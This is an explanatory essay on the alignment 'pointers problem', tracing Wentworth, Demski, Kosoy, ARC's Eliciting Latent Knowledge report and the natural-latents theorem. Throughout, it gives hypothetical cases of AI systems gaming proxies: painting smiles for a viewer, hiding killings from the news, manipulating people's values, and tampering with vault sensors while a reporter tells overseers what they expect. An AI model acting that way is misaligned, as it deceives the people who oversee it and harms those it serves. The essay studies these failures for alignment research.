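Now suppose an AI can act on 100 such strangers. The viewer gets one photograph of each, doesn't know what the AI did, and judges each photograph separately. On average, the results are:

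| What the AI does | People who are happy | People who smile | Number the viewer expects to be happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| Makes 20 unhappy people happy | 70 | 69 | 60 |
| Makes everyone happy | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| Paints a smile on everyone | 50 | 100 | 82 |

The viewer's estimate is accurate as long as the AI does nothing. But an AI that maximizes the estimate will choose the paint even if making everyone happy takes no effort, because one happy person in ten doesn't smile for the photograph.

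Wentworth argued that people want others to be happy, not just to believe they are. A commenter disagreed. He thought he cared whether a friend was secretly depressed because he would probably find out eventually and be upset, so he ultimately cared about his own later estimates. This may be true of friends, but it doesn't fit the plaque example, because the customer will never find out. Anyone who would pay extra for a more reliable engraver seems to care about the engraving itself.

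### Ghosts

If people's values depend on the true state of things, each variable they value needs a true state. Wentworth gives the happiness of ghosts as an example of a variable that may not have one. Someone who believes in ghosts might want them to be happy, not just to think they are. That person's network has a variable for a ghost's happiness, which they may estimate from noises in the attic. If there are no ghosts, no fact would make the estimate right or wrong.

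Wentworth called it a type error to speak of human values "actually being satisfied", because human values are defined inside human world models. In programming, a type error occurs when an operation receives a kind of data it can't take, such as when a program tries to find the square root of a name.

Saying that people really value physical states doesn't help, because they had values before anyone knew about quantum fields, and they don't care about molecules as such. The inputs to a person's values therefore seem to be both the actual state of the world and a set of high-level objects, some of which may not exist. Wentworth found both claims convincing and wanted to know how they could be true together.

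Some readers thought ghosts were a small problem. One suggested that the AI could do whatever would make ghosts happy if they were real, using the person's beliefs as its only source of information. Another said that people and their AIs would waste some effort on things that don't exist, but that nothing worse would happen. These answers are reasonable if the person only leaves out a saucer of milk for the ghosts, but less reassuring if most of the person's other values depend on something that doesn't exist, as with the believer in the discussion of Wei Dai's post who cares about God's displeasure more than anything else.

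### The definition

Wentworth defined the pointers problem with two questions. First, which functions of which variables, if any, in the environment or another world model correspond to the latent variables in a person's world model? Second, what does "correspond" mean, in terms concrete enough to use in an AI's objective?

He chose the name "pointers problem" because of how people experience the variables in their own models. They experience "tree" as a thing in the outside world that they can walk up to and learn about, not as a variable in a model. The variable works like a pointer, and the problem is to find what it points to.

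The problem can't always have a solution, because nothing in the world corresponds to a ghost, and probably nothing corresponds to a perpetual motion machine. But Wentworth thought at least some variables match real structures. Trees are a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and someone who examines one tree learns something about the others. Even an alien with a very different world model could notice this pattern and use it to make predictions. A solution would therefore have to identify which variables match something in the world and what each one matches.

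Wentworth argued that it isn't even clear what it would mean for an AI to learn human values without access to the latent variables they depend on, because learning a function requires having its inputs. He compared it to learning to imitate grep, a program that searches text, without any text or any way to receive it.

Wentworth called this "the primary conceptual barrier to alignment", except for AI that purely imitates people. He also hoped readers would conclude that "it's not the 'values' part that's conceptually difficult, it's the 'pointers' part." This separates reference from content much more clearly than Yudkowsky had in 2004. In the smiles example, the content of the viewer's goal is the single word "happy", and a longer description of the goal would not stop the AI from painting faces. It doesn't follow that the content of human values is easy to specify, and Wentworth gave no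 argument that it is.

### Four ways to fail

Wentworth used the model to explain several failures that can look unrelated. In his opening example, an AI tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. Some of these worlds contain a genocide in a distant country. The AI doesn't yet know that the genocide matters, so it doesn't point it out, and the person notices only when the pictures happen to include news coverage of mass graves.

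Suppose mass graves appear in the news in 10 out of 100 worlds with a genocide. The hypothesis "this person wants no genocide" then makes the wrong prediction for the other 90, which the person ranks as if they were peaceful. The hypothesis "this person wants no mass graves in the news" gets all 100 right. An AI that adopts the second hypothesis might reasonably conclude that the person would like any killing to stay hidden.

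The AI has optimised the person's estimate, E[*u*(*X*)], instead of *u*(*X*). Wentworth noted that this explanation assumes a solution to the pointers problem, because an estimate can be wrong only if there is a true value that it differs from.

An obvious remedy is to have the person rank the AI's actions instead of pictures of the results. The AI then tries to maximise E[*u*(*X*) | do(*X*_AI = *x*)], the utility the person expects from each action. This works for the painted smiles. A viewer who hears about the paint lowers their estimate of each stranger's chance of happiness from 0.82 to 0.5 and prefers the plan that makes everyone happy.

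But the person now has to predict what the AI's actions will do, and may not be able to think through all the consequences. Their world model may be too inaccurate, or may be unable to represent the action at all. Wentworth's example was genetic engineering, which might not fit into the world model of a premodern thinker.

It is also unclear what would make a model accurate. People normally judge a model by how well it predicts what they see, but here it has to be right about variables they can't see. Suppose a second viewer thinks that only 30% of strangers are happy, that happy people smile in 90% of photographs, and that unhappy people smile in 40%. This viewer expects 55% of strangers to smile (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55), as the first does. If they see only one photograph of each stranger, their models will always predict smiles equally well. Yet after seeing a smile, the first viewer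 thinks the stranger is happy with probability 0.82, and the second with probability 0.49. Other kinds of data, such as several photographs of each person, could help to decide between these models, but no data could help to decide between models of ghosts.

An AI might instead infer people's values from how they behave. Researchers already knew that this is hard because people are irrational, but Wentworth argued that it fails even for his ideal agent. People may value the happiness of strangers they can't affect, and none of their choices will reveal that they do.

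In reply to a comment, he showed that the gap is much wider than that. Let *o* be everything the person observes and *a* everything they do, and define a new utility function

*u*′(*o*, *a*) = E[*u*(*X*) | *o*, *a*].

The function *u*′ contains no latent variables because it replaces them with their average given what the person has seen and done. An agent that maximises *u*′ makes the same choices as one that maximises *u*.

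For the viewer, *u*′ is 0.82 when they see a smile, 0.11 when they don't, and 0.5 when they see a smile they painted themselves. Someone with this utility function has no more reason to paint faces than someone who cares about happiness, so an observer can't tell from their behavior which function they have. But it matters a great deal which one the AI adopts. If the AI secretly paints the smile, the viewer sees a smile they didn't paint, so *u*′ is 0.82, while the true probability of happiness is still 0.5.

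Another commenter thought behaviour could reveal how much people value strangers they will never meet, for example through what they give to charity. Wentworth replied that people may also care about those they can't significantly affect, such as prisoners in North Korea, and that choices contain too little information in any case. If someone gives a dollar to one of 1,000 people, an observer learns only that they preferred this recipient to each of the others. That choice conveys at most about 10 bits, while a complete ranking of all 1,000 takes about 8,500. More choices would reveal more of the ranking, but not the parts that never affect a choice. The commenter's method also required a list of the beings whose welfare counts, and Wentworth pointed out that "a being whose welfare counts" is one more latent variable in someone's world model. The commenter answered that even people who can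 hardly affect the prisoners can vote, lobby or look for ways to help, and that how much they do indicates how much they care. That is a fair reply about the prisoners, but it doesn't solve the problem that choices contain too little information.

The last failure concerns errors in the human's model. Steinhardt had warned that an AI with a mis-specified model might infer the wrong utility function from people's behaviour. Wentworth thought the problem was more fundamental, because the inputs to that function are variables in the human's model, which may also be mis-specified. Engineers can't replace that model with a better one, as they can with an AI's.

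### The dilemma

An AI that tries to help a person must therefore use either the person's world model, which may predict badly, or a better model, in which the things the person values may be undefined.

Suppose a medieval physician wants a patient's four humours, the bodily fluids on which health was thought to depend, to be in balance. If the AI uses the physician's model, it expects bloodletting to cure a fever, and the patient gets worse. If it uses a model with bacteria and an immune system, it predicts the fever well but has no variable for the balance of the humours, so it can't calculate the physician's utility. The physician presumably also wants the patient to live, and "alive" carries over to the new model much better. Some of what people value today may carry over poorly, as the humours did, and it might take a much better model of the world to tell which values those are.

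Let *Y* be the variables in the AI's model. The AI needs a function *g* that computes the person's variables from *Y*, so that it can use its own predictions to maximise the expected value of *u*(*g*(*Y*)). The pointers problem is to find *g*, or to show that some of the person's variables can't be computed from *Y*.

One commenter questioned whether a person has a single utility function or world model to translate from. He thought there were many reasonable ways to describe someone's values, just as there are many fractions close to pi, and that the best choice depends on its purpose. Wentworth replied with the example of a robot whose programmer has given it a utility function. An observer could describe the robot's circuits as having many different goals, but "the utility function I programmed" would still refer to only one of them. The reply is convincing for the robot because the programmer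 can find the relevant lines of code, but it works for people only if their brains contain something similar.

The function *g* does the same job as de Blanc's map φ, which let his agent value new states by looking up their old counterparts. Kosoy found the two problems very similar when she reviewed Wentworth's post. But the problem is harder with two agents than with one. De Blanc's agent kept the same sensors and motors when it changed models, so it could compare the models by what they predicted it would see. A person and an AI have different senses and can do different things. De Blanc's programmers also wrote the original utility function, whereas an AI has to learn a person's utility function along with the variables it applies to.

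The greatest difference is access to the models. De Blanc could calculate φ for the corridor because he had both models as tables of probabilities. In Wentworth's problem, neither the AI nor its designers can read the person's model directly. They can watch what the person does, perhaps examine the brain as a physical system, and ask the person questions, though people have only partial and unreliable knowledge of how their own minds represent the world.

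## 2021 and 2022: Replies that divided the problem and formalised it

On 5 January 2021, about seven weeks after Wentworth's post, Demski published *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*. Conversations about the post had convinced him that readers were confusing several related problems, and he listed five. The table applies each to an AI meant to reduce depression, Demski's own example for the fourth.

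| Problem | How it could arise for an AI that is supposed to reduce depression |
|---|---|
| Amplified values | People can't think through a plan's effects well enough to judge it |
| Compressed pointers | Programmers need a short instruction that gets the AI to learn what people want |
| Identifiability | People's behaviour fits many different accounts of what they want |
| Ontology mismatch | The AI's model contains symptoms but nothing that corresponds to "depression" |
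| Wireheading and manipulation | The AI persuades people to care less about depression |

Demski read Wentworth's post as mainly about ontology mismatch and partly about amplified values. The post also touches on identifiability, since Wentworth argued that choices can't reveal everything a person values.

All five matter because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimises for it. Demski took this to mean that an approximate version of human values is almost never good enough. One commenter found the word "approximate" odd, because people are inconsistent and there may be no exact set of values to approximate.

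Even a perfect model of human judgement wouldn't be enough, because people can't inspect a whole future and may miss something as serious as the unreported genocide in Wentworth's example. "Amplified" values are the ones people would express if they could judge such things properly. Attempts to define them include Coherent Extrapolated Volition and debate, in which AIs argue for and against a plan and people decide which side wins. Debate works best if every terrible plan has a flaw that someone can put into words. A commenter was pessimistic about this, because people might care about features of a future that no debate of practical length could establish.

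### Several explanations of the same behaviour

Demski relied on a result about identifiability from Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer who knows all of the person's behaviour, π, learns only that *p*(*R*) = π. For any reward function, some planner makes this equation true.

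Suppose a woman always chooses tea over coffee. She may want tea and choose well, or she may want coffee and always choose what she likes least. She may also have no preference and drink tea out of habit. In the first explanation, a planner *p* turns her reward function *R* into her behaviour π. To get the second, let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, so reversing both her wants and her planner leaves her behaviour unchanged.

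The usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, does little to separate the right explanation from the reversed one, because reversing two signs adds very little to the length of a description. An explanation by pure habit is probably simpler than either, because it requires no account of the person's biases beyond the behaviour itself. The result depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity, since someone could invent one in which the right explanation is the shortest.

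Whatever the AI does, its result will fall short of the best by at least half the largest possible shortfall under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an AI needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which it can't get from observation alone. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they presumably share some of these assumptions. A commenter on Demski's post added that nobody would naturally think other people want misery and always fail to get it, partly because people understand others by comparison with themselves. This may explain why people avoid the mistake, but a machine would need another reason to.

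Demski pointed out that rational people pose a similar difficulty. Theorems that derive a unique utility function from choices usually require far more choices than anyone makes. Leonard Savage's theorem, for example, uses preferences between all the ways of assigning outcomes to states of the world. Only 10 states and 5 outcomes give 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, assignments, and many would describe situations that could never happen.

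### Depression as a hidden cause

Even if an AI learned a person's beliefs and values exactly, they would be stated in the person's ontology, which might differ from the AI's. Demski illustrated this with depression, which people usually talk about as a single condition that causes symptoms such as poor sleep and low mood. According to Demski, many psychologists think it is instead a set of problems that reinforce one another, with no single cause.

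People have good reason to use the simpler model. With five symptoms, each either present or absent, it takes 31 numbers to give the probability of every combination. A model with one hidden condition that affects each symptom separately needs only 11, one for how common the condition is and ten for how often each symptom occurs with and without it. The smaller model is easier to store and faster to use, so it is worth using if it predicts about as well. But someone who uses it also comes to treat "depressed" as a further fact about a person, which could in principle be true or false whatever the symptoms, and may care about that fact for its own sake.

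Demski imagined that people could understand only the hidden-condition model, while an AI understood the links between symptoms in detail but had no variable for depression. The AI should be able to treat people better, perhaps by finding which link to break first, but without that variable it can't directly pursue the goal "eliminate depression". It could convince people that depression had been cured, which would be a disaster, or adopt their model and give them worse treatment.

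Wentworth's approach is to translate human concepts into the terms of the AI's model. For example, the AI might count someone as depressed if they have at least three of the five symptoms. That would include a healthy mother who is sleepless, tired and unable to concentrate because of a new baby. A threshold of four would exclude her, but also some people who need help. Demski objected that there may be no good translation, and he didn't want the AI to just use the least bad one. Wentworth had been more optimistic in an exchange under his own post. He thought a general method of matching models probably exists, as long as it can report an error when it finds no match, though he agreed that there is no obviously right way to handle the errors.

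Demski's alternative starts from the person's desire for the AI's estimates of depression to be right. The AI should therefore use models that people believe track the things they care about. People can reasonably trust someone else's judgement of depression above their own. Demski's example is a psychiatrist who has also trained in philosophy and research psychology, and has won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments.

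Suppose a woman believes she can tell whether someone is depressed 80% of the time, that the AI can do so 95% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 people, she expects to disagree with the AI about 23, and expects the AI to be right in 19 of those cases. By her own beliefs, she should usually defer to it when they disagree. If engineers instead rewarded the AI for agreeing with her, it would do best by copying her mistakes or talking her into its own. Demski therefore wanted the AI's estimates to match the true value of the variable as people understand it, rather than people's estimates of that value.

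The 95% figure is the weak point, because nobody can compare the AI's diagnoses with depression itself. The woman's trust has to rest on other evidence, such as treatments that seem to work. An AI that was good at producing this kind of evidence could gain her trust without deserving it, just as a medieval physician might have trusted an astrologer more than himself. Demski accepted that the standard is subjective. If a hidden variable doesn't objectively exist, people have to decide what would count as a better model of it. They might even approve of an AI that dropped the idea of depression and restated their values in terms of the linked symptoms.

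### The ghosts of one's ancestors

Wentworth's example of the happiness of ghosts had confused some readers, so Demski developed it in three versions.

In the first, a person and almost everyone they know try to keep the ghosts of their ancestors happy. They use the ghosts to explain why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. Learning that there are no ghosts would affect most of their moral reasoning.

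Demski's second version makes this less serious. The person might explain all their values to a stranger in terms of ghosts, yet still be able to judge situations with no ghosts in them. Their existing beliefs would determine how they responded to the news, and an AI that understood them well enough could work out that response.

In the third version, the person doesn't trust that response. They would eventually find something to believe and something to do, but they can't tell now whether it would be good. They might keep honesty and family loyalty and drop only the explanation. They might give up everything the ghosts had justified, which would leave physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they might try to separate what they would have valued anyway from what the belief had distorted. An AI could predict which option the person would choose, but the prediction wouldn't show that the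 choice was right. Demski thought the person would need philosophical help, and called this the essence of the ontology mismatch problem.

A commenter replied that only a few of a person's values depend on any one concept. Someone who stops believing in ghosts still wants to protect their family, because most of their reasons for doing so never involved ghosts. One could invent a mind whose values nearly all depended on a single mistaken belief, but the commenter didn't find that very worrying. Another reader thought that even someone who lights incense "for the ghosts" has mixed motives. That person may also want to fit in, or may simply like incense, and those motives would remain without the belief.

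These replies are convincing for a single concept, but Demski's wider worry was that an AI might predict the world accurately without most of the concepts people use to express their values. A reader answered that people can want more tables or happiness even if neither is fundamental, and that the AI could learn people's concepts, adjust them in ways people would endorse, and use the adjusted versions. Demski agreed, but said many AI designs don't do this, and many people thought an AI should use its own better concepts instead.

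A later example shows why the adjustment can be hard even for a helpful person. In *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, Jozdien (2024) imagined an 18th-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. A plain "no" might lead him to ignore their suffering. One could explain that souls aren't really what he cares about and introduce him to theories of welfare and moral status, but Jozdien doubted he would stay to listen.

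### How new was the problem?

Vanessa Kosoy also reviewed *The Pointers Problem*. She considered its question important but "not that novel", since de Blanc had asked something very similar about one agent changing its ontology and Wentworth himself credited Demski. She wrote that causal networks might be a better way to study the question, but that the post did little to show it. She still expected many readers to benefit from another explanation with a different emphasis.

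In his own review, Wentworth instead credited his post with using ordinary decision theory to state precisely a problem that had been hard even to think about. Demski largely agreed, and wrote that the post described a specific problem in a way that nothing else quite had. The AI Alignment Forum's topic page, also titled *The Pointers Problem*, credits Wentworth with introducing the concept. But it first describes the problem as finding the function that connects a chair in an agent's model to a chair in the world, a question much older than his post. His more original contribution was to place the values in a person's model and the predictions in an AI's, and to show how several familiar failures follow from this.

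### One fixed ontology and many hypotheses

Kosoy mainly criticised Wentworth for giving the user a fixed world model. People learn, so she thought it better to treat the user's model as a prior, a set of hypotheses with a starting probability for each. This suggests a way out of Wentworth's dilemma. A physician who believes in the four humours may also give some probability to other accounts of disease, and so can have views about what would be good if the humours don't exist. But the physician's utility function has to apply under every hypothesis in the prior.

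Kosoy sketched a construction that makes this possible. It begins with a fixed ontological model, which describes the world in the terms that the user's values depend on and gives each state a reward *r*. Each hypothesis in the prior has its own states, which can be much more detailed, and an interpretation map ι that assigns each of them to a state of the ontological model. The reward of a detailed state *s* is *r*(ι(*s*)).

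For depression, the ontological model might have two states, "well" with a reward of 1 and "depressed" with a reward of 0. One hypothesis could contain a single hidden condition. Another could contain only the five linked symptoms, which have 32 possible combinations, and its map could assign the 16 combinations with three or more symptoms to "depressed". A user who doesn't know which hypothesis is right can calculate the expected reward of a treatment under each one and weight the results by each hypothesis's probability.

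The map must also be consistent with the ontological model's rules for how states change and what the user observes. If those rules gave a treated patient exactly a 50% chance of recovery, the chance would have to be 50% under every hypothesis, and the user could never learn how well the treatment works. Kosoy therefore left the rules partly open. For example, they might only require the chance to be between 10% and 90%, so it could be 30% under one hypothesis and 70% under another. The model does this by using sets of probability distributions instead of single ones.

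These sets come from infra-Bayesianism, a theory Kosoy helped develop. She explained in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022) that the theory is meant to analyse learning when one can't assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

The composite reward *r*∘ι has the same form as de Blanc's translated utility function, *U*∘φ. De Blanc's agent adopted a new model first and then searched for a map back to the old one. In Kosoy's construction, every hypothesis already has a map, so the user can switch between hypotheses without redefining any values. But the user can't consider a theory that has no map into the ontological model. If every state of that model contained either happy ghosts or unhappy ones, every hypothesis would have to describe a world with ghosts. Kosoy thought the model could be general enough to fit many possible worlds, but someone would have to include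 a state without ghosts from the start.

Another difficulty arises when two hypotheses predict exactly the same observations but have different maps. One might count three symptoms as depression and the other four. Any evidence is equally probable under both, so no amount of it changes the relative probability the user assigns to them. Kosoy's earlier *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* avoided this problem by requiring that some experiment could estimate the reward. In her review, she left open what an agent could be guaranteed to learn in such cases.

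### How could the AI do better than the user?

Kosoy agreed with Demski that the AI should use the user's prior as well as the user's utility function, because running the AI should be rational by the user's own standards. In Demski's example, an AI that thinks the moon is made of blue cheese could know someone's utility function perfectly and still make plans that the person had no reason to trust. Demski also argued that nothing would be lost by using the person's prior, because if the person would come to trust the AI's model, an AI that started from the person's prior would come to trust it too.

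Inferring someone's prior and utility function from their behaviour requires assuming that they act nearly as well as that prior allows. An AI with the same prior and goal then seems to have almost no room to improve on them.

Kosoy answered that the AI would have different ways to observe and act than the user. It might monitor the sleep of thousands of patients, which the user can't do. She recognised that this could seem unsatisfactory, because people expect an AI to be more intelligent and not just better equipped. But in an approach she called Turing reinforcement learning, a programmable computer counts as equipment. The AI runs programs on it and observes the results, which in effect gives the AI a richer set of hypotheses than the user has.

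This is a good answer for a nearly rational user, like Wentworth's ideal person. For real people, one still has to separate their beliefs from their mistakes in reasoning, the kind of problem Armstrong and Mindermann had described. Demski had found that readers disliked the idea of an AI adopting human beliefs because those are often irrational. He replied that the AI should use the prior people would endorse on reflection. That target is more attractive, but someone then has to define the reflection, as with amplified values.

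### Feedback as a proxy

An AI that knew a person's beliefs and values could still have a reason to change them. Demski considered having the AI serve only the person's values at the present moment, which its later actions can't affect. Its goal would then change whenever the person's values did. Demski thought this would make the AI no more inconsistent than the person, although a commenter pointed out that a more capable agent could do more damage with the same inconsistency.

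Another proposal, which Demski thought came from Stuart Armstrong, was for the AI to make its plans as if it couldn't influence the person's values. Someone would first have to decide which kinds of influence count as manipulation. The resulting plans might also be strange. In Demski's example, Sally built the AI and is in a room with Ben, who is as easily persuaded as she is. The AI would plan as if its words could affect Ben but not Sally, although both would hear them and react the same way.

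Demski also suggested giving an AI feedback on how it thinks about its goal. Even if the hypothesis "reward comes from the button" predicted rewards slightly better than "reward comes from doing the task", people could tell the AI that the second is the better way to understand its training. They could also tell it that a plan to manipulate them rests on a misunderstanding of what they want. Feedback on outputs alone can't make these corrections, just as labels alone couldn't teach an agent to care about the strawberry rather than the button.

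The AI would then have to treat all feedback, including feedback about its thinking, as only a proxy for what people value. Demski noted that this resembled Yudkowsky's approach in *Creating Friendly AI*, which treated programmers' statements as evidence about Friendliness, though he didn't think the 2001 document contained enough to make the idea work.

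## 2021 to 2026: Looking for human concepts inside trained networks

In 2008, Shane Legg suggested that a capable machine would learn good models of human concepts without help, and that its makers could then find those models inside it and make them its goals. By the 2020s, engineers were training large neural networks whose ontologies nobody had written. Not knowing how a system represents the world, which is one half of Arbital's ontology identification problem, had become a practical problem. If a network contained anything that corresponded to "diamond", it was somewhere in the network's trained parameters.

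### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner can't operate it. A network called the predictor takes recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and a program searches for actions that lead to videos they like.

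The search might find actions that replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture in front of the lens, much as the warm-room machine held a lamp to its thermometer. But to predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. ARC called the task of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

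The obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" Engineers would train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to know the answer, and hope it also answered harder questions correctly.

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor and the person both reason with networks of linked variables, like the causal network in Wentworth's 2020 post. The predictor might have one variable for each position in space, recording what is there. The person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". One possible reporter, the direct translator, computes the value of the person's variable by checking the predictor's variable for each position. Another, the human simulator, computes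 what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video alone.

| What happens | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | In the vault | In the vault |
| A thief carries it out in full view | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and clumsily tapes a photograph over the lens | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a flawless fake picture | Gone | In the vault |

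Only the last case distinguishes the two reporters, and people watching the video would label it wrongly. If people labeled every case in the training data correctly, both reporters fit the data perfectly. If the data contain a mistake, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces the mistake.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that Yudkowsky's strawberry and button example had the same structure. They thought he had focused on errors in the labels, while they were more worried about what happens when the labels have no errors. The result then depends on which reporter training finds first, and they saw no guarantee that it would be the translator.

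### Better data and added penalties

ARC proposed training strategies and then looked for any possible situation, however unlikely, in which each would fail. One strategy was to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and label the result. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses, and the operator exploits one while an observer checks only three others and notices nothing. The operator's label would be right, and a reporter that simulated this observer would be wrong. But a reporter that simulated an observer who checked all 100 would also match the operator's labels, and it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

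AI assistants could teach people more physics, but for some knowledge, training a network might still be more efficient than explaining it to people. Another idea was to search for the change to the human world model that would most improve its predictions, and have people adopt it. In the worst case, the best model would have no variable for a diamond or a robber. People could then predict the video perfectly without being able to say whether the diamond was in the room.

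Since better data might not be enough, ARC also considered penalties that would make the human simulator harder to learn. With a smaller predictor, a penalty on complexity could favour the translator, which only has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the simulator has to contain an entire human world model. As the predictor grows, the simulator stays the same size, but the translator might need to be larger because there are more layers between the predictor's variables and human ones. In an invented example where the simulator takes a billion bits, the penalty would favour a translator of a million bits, but a much larger predictor might need a translator of two billion bits, and the penalty would then favour the simulator.

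Another penalty would apply to reporters that use the later stages of the predictor's calculation. The simulator needs the finished video, while the translator can answer once the calculation has established where the diamond is. This penalty could fail if a thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is clear that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the thief will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it finds that either the diamond is safe or the owner will think so can therefore answer earlier than an honest one.

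People could also compare the reporter's answers across similar situations. If it reported tampering when a screen was visibly torn but not in a nearly identical case with an intact screen, they might suspect a simulator. ARC thought a more elaborate reporter could probably learn to pass whatever checks people could apply.

These counterexamples show that no known method was sure to work, but not how often the simple approach would fail on real networks. The report allowed that the simple approach might work in practice. For a system that had to be used soon, Christiano and colleagues recommended training many different reporters and rejecting a plan if any of them reported tampering. Christiano put the chance that ELK had a worst-case solution at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

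### ARC's debt to earlier work

The report used "ontology identification" for the part of ELK in which a learned model reasons with probabilities and the difficulty is matching its variables to human ones. It cited de Blanc's 2011 paper, Soares's report on realistic world-models and Arbital's article on the subject. It described de Blanc's paper as the first account of the problem that the report's authors knew of, and acknowledged that people at MIRI had been interested in the problem long before ARC was. Its list of related problems included Taylor and colleagues' environmental goals and Wentworth's pointers problem, which it called "essentially equivalent to ontology identification".

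A footnote points out that de Blanc's method would not solve ELK, because it would translate a state with tampered sensors into the state those sensors appear to show, as it would with the lamp in the warm room.

ARC also narrowed the older question. On Arbital, that question had included cases such as carbon-14 and chimpanzees, where a better model forces a choice about what a word should cover. Christiano and colleagues set aside both these cases and the complexity and incoherence of human values. They asked only for correct answers to straightforward questions, so their problem was almost entirely about reference.

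They hoped this would be enough to define a good goal. People could score possible futures using ordinary facts, such as whether anyone had been hurt and whether people still had their options open, and leave harder judgements to their future selves. As in Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the programmers would not have to write down human values, but they would need reliable answers about which people were alive and unharmed in each future.

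### An argument against automation

A reply to ARC's report examined whether any automatic procedure could do this safely. Under its definition, a safe procedure is given correct labels for a limited set of easy cases and must find a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and that correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. The definition allows the assumption that the predictor's calculations come reasonably close to what the answer requires.

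If such a procedure always works, engineers can add the new answers to the easy set, run the procedure again, and continue until no cases remain. The result would answer every case correctly, although people had labelled only a few easy ones. The reply described this as hard to believe, because some answers depend on what people value, and nobody had put that information into the data. It acknowledged that it had no proof that this was impossible.

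In discussion, one researcher gave the example of a surgical plan that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because it can't digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond is as good as the original. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would ask "Is the dog healthy?" and get no warning. A system has to know what people want from a dog and from a diamond to see that mirroring is a drastic change only for the dog.

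Commenters replied that the reporter doesn't have to settle every case. It could answer "unclear" about the mirrored dog, and the planner could choose a different plan with a definite "yes". Repeating the procedure might also fall well short of covering everything, because the guarantee is only plausible for questions with plain answers. This seems right, but the reporter still has to recognise which cases are unclear. The example's author granted that asking whether the dog will be able to eat would expose the plan. A longer list of questions would therefore have prevented this failure, which makes it a failure of content, the part ARC had hoped to leave to people.

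### Natural latents

ARC looked for a method that would work however strange the predictor's concepts were. Wentworth instead asked when two minds can be sure that their concepts match. The natural abstractions hypothesis is that the structure of the world leads many different minds to similar concepts. It extends Wentworth's earlier remark that even an alien might notice trees.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved one version of the idea in *Natural Latents*. They started from the philosopher W. V. Quine's point that two theories can make identical predictions with completely different internal parts. In practice, though, concepts often seem to agree. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have found most of its possible meanings before they hear it.

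The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob. For the pointers problem, Alice can be the person and Bob the AI. Both predict two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each explains them with a latent variable, *Λ*_A for Alice and *Λ*_B for Bob. There are two assumptions:

- Agreement on observables: the agents give the same probabilities to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂.
- Mediation: each agent's latent variable accounts for everything that *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common, so that P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *Λ*) = P(*X*₁ | *Λ*) P(*X*₂ | *Λ*).

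Alice can then be certain that *Λ*_A = *g*(*Λ*_B) for some function *g*, whatever latent variable Bob uses, if and only if hers also satisfies a condition called redundancy. This requires that either part of the world alone be enough to work out its value:

*Λ*_A = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

The proof starts by fixing any value of Bob's variable. By mediation, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are then independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. But by redundancy they are always equal, and two independent quantities can't always be equal unless neither varies. Each value of Bob's variable therefore fixes the value of Alice's. In the other direction, Bob can use a copy of *X*₁ or a copy of *X*₂ as his latent variable, so Alice's variable has to be computable from each, which is the redundancy condition.

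In real cases the theorem's conditions hold only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell proved a version with errors measured in bits of uncertainty. In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this. Either batch is nearly always enough to predict the other's result, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias can work out the result with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

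Temperature is another of their examples. In a gas at equilibrium, any fair-sized portion gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one portion adds almost no information about a distant one. De Blanc's agent lost its temperature goal when it changed its physics. If the old temperature was a natural latent over two portions of gas, and the new physics agrees with the old about those portions and explains what they have in common, then something in the new physics must determine the old temperature. A room with a heater in one corner fits these conditions less well, because the air beside the heater gives a higher estimate than the air by the window.

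### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem answers one of the two questions in Wentworth's 2020 definition by specifying that variables "correspond" when one determines the other. The second question is which functions of which variables correspond. For that, the theorem gives a condition under which *g* must exist, but it doesn't identify *g*. Wentworth and Lorell noted that agents would still have to figure out which words refer to which natural latents over which parts of the world.

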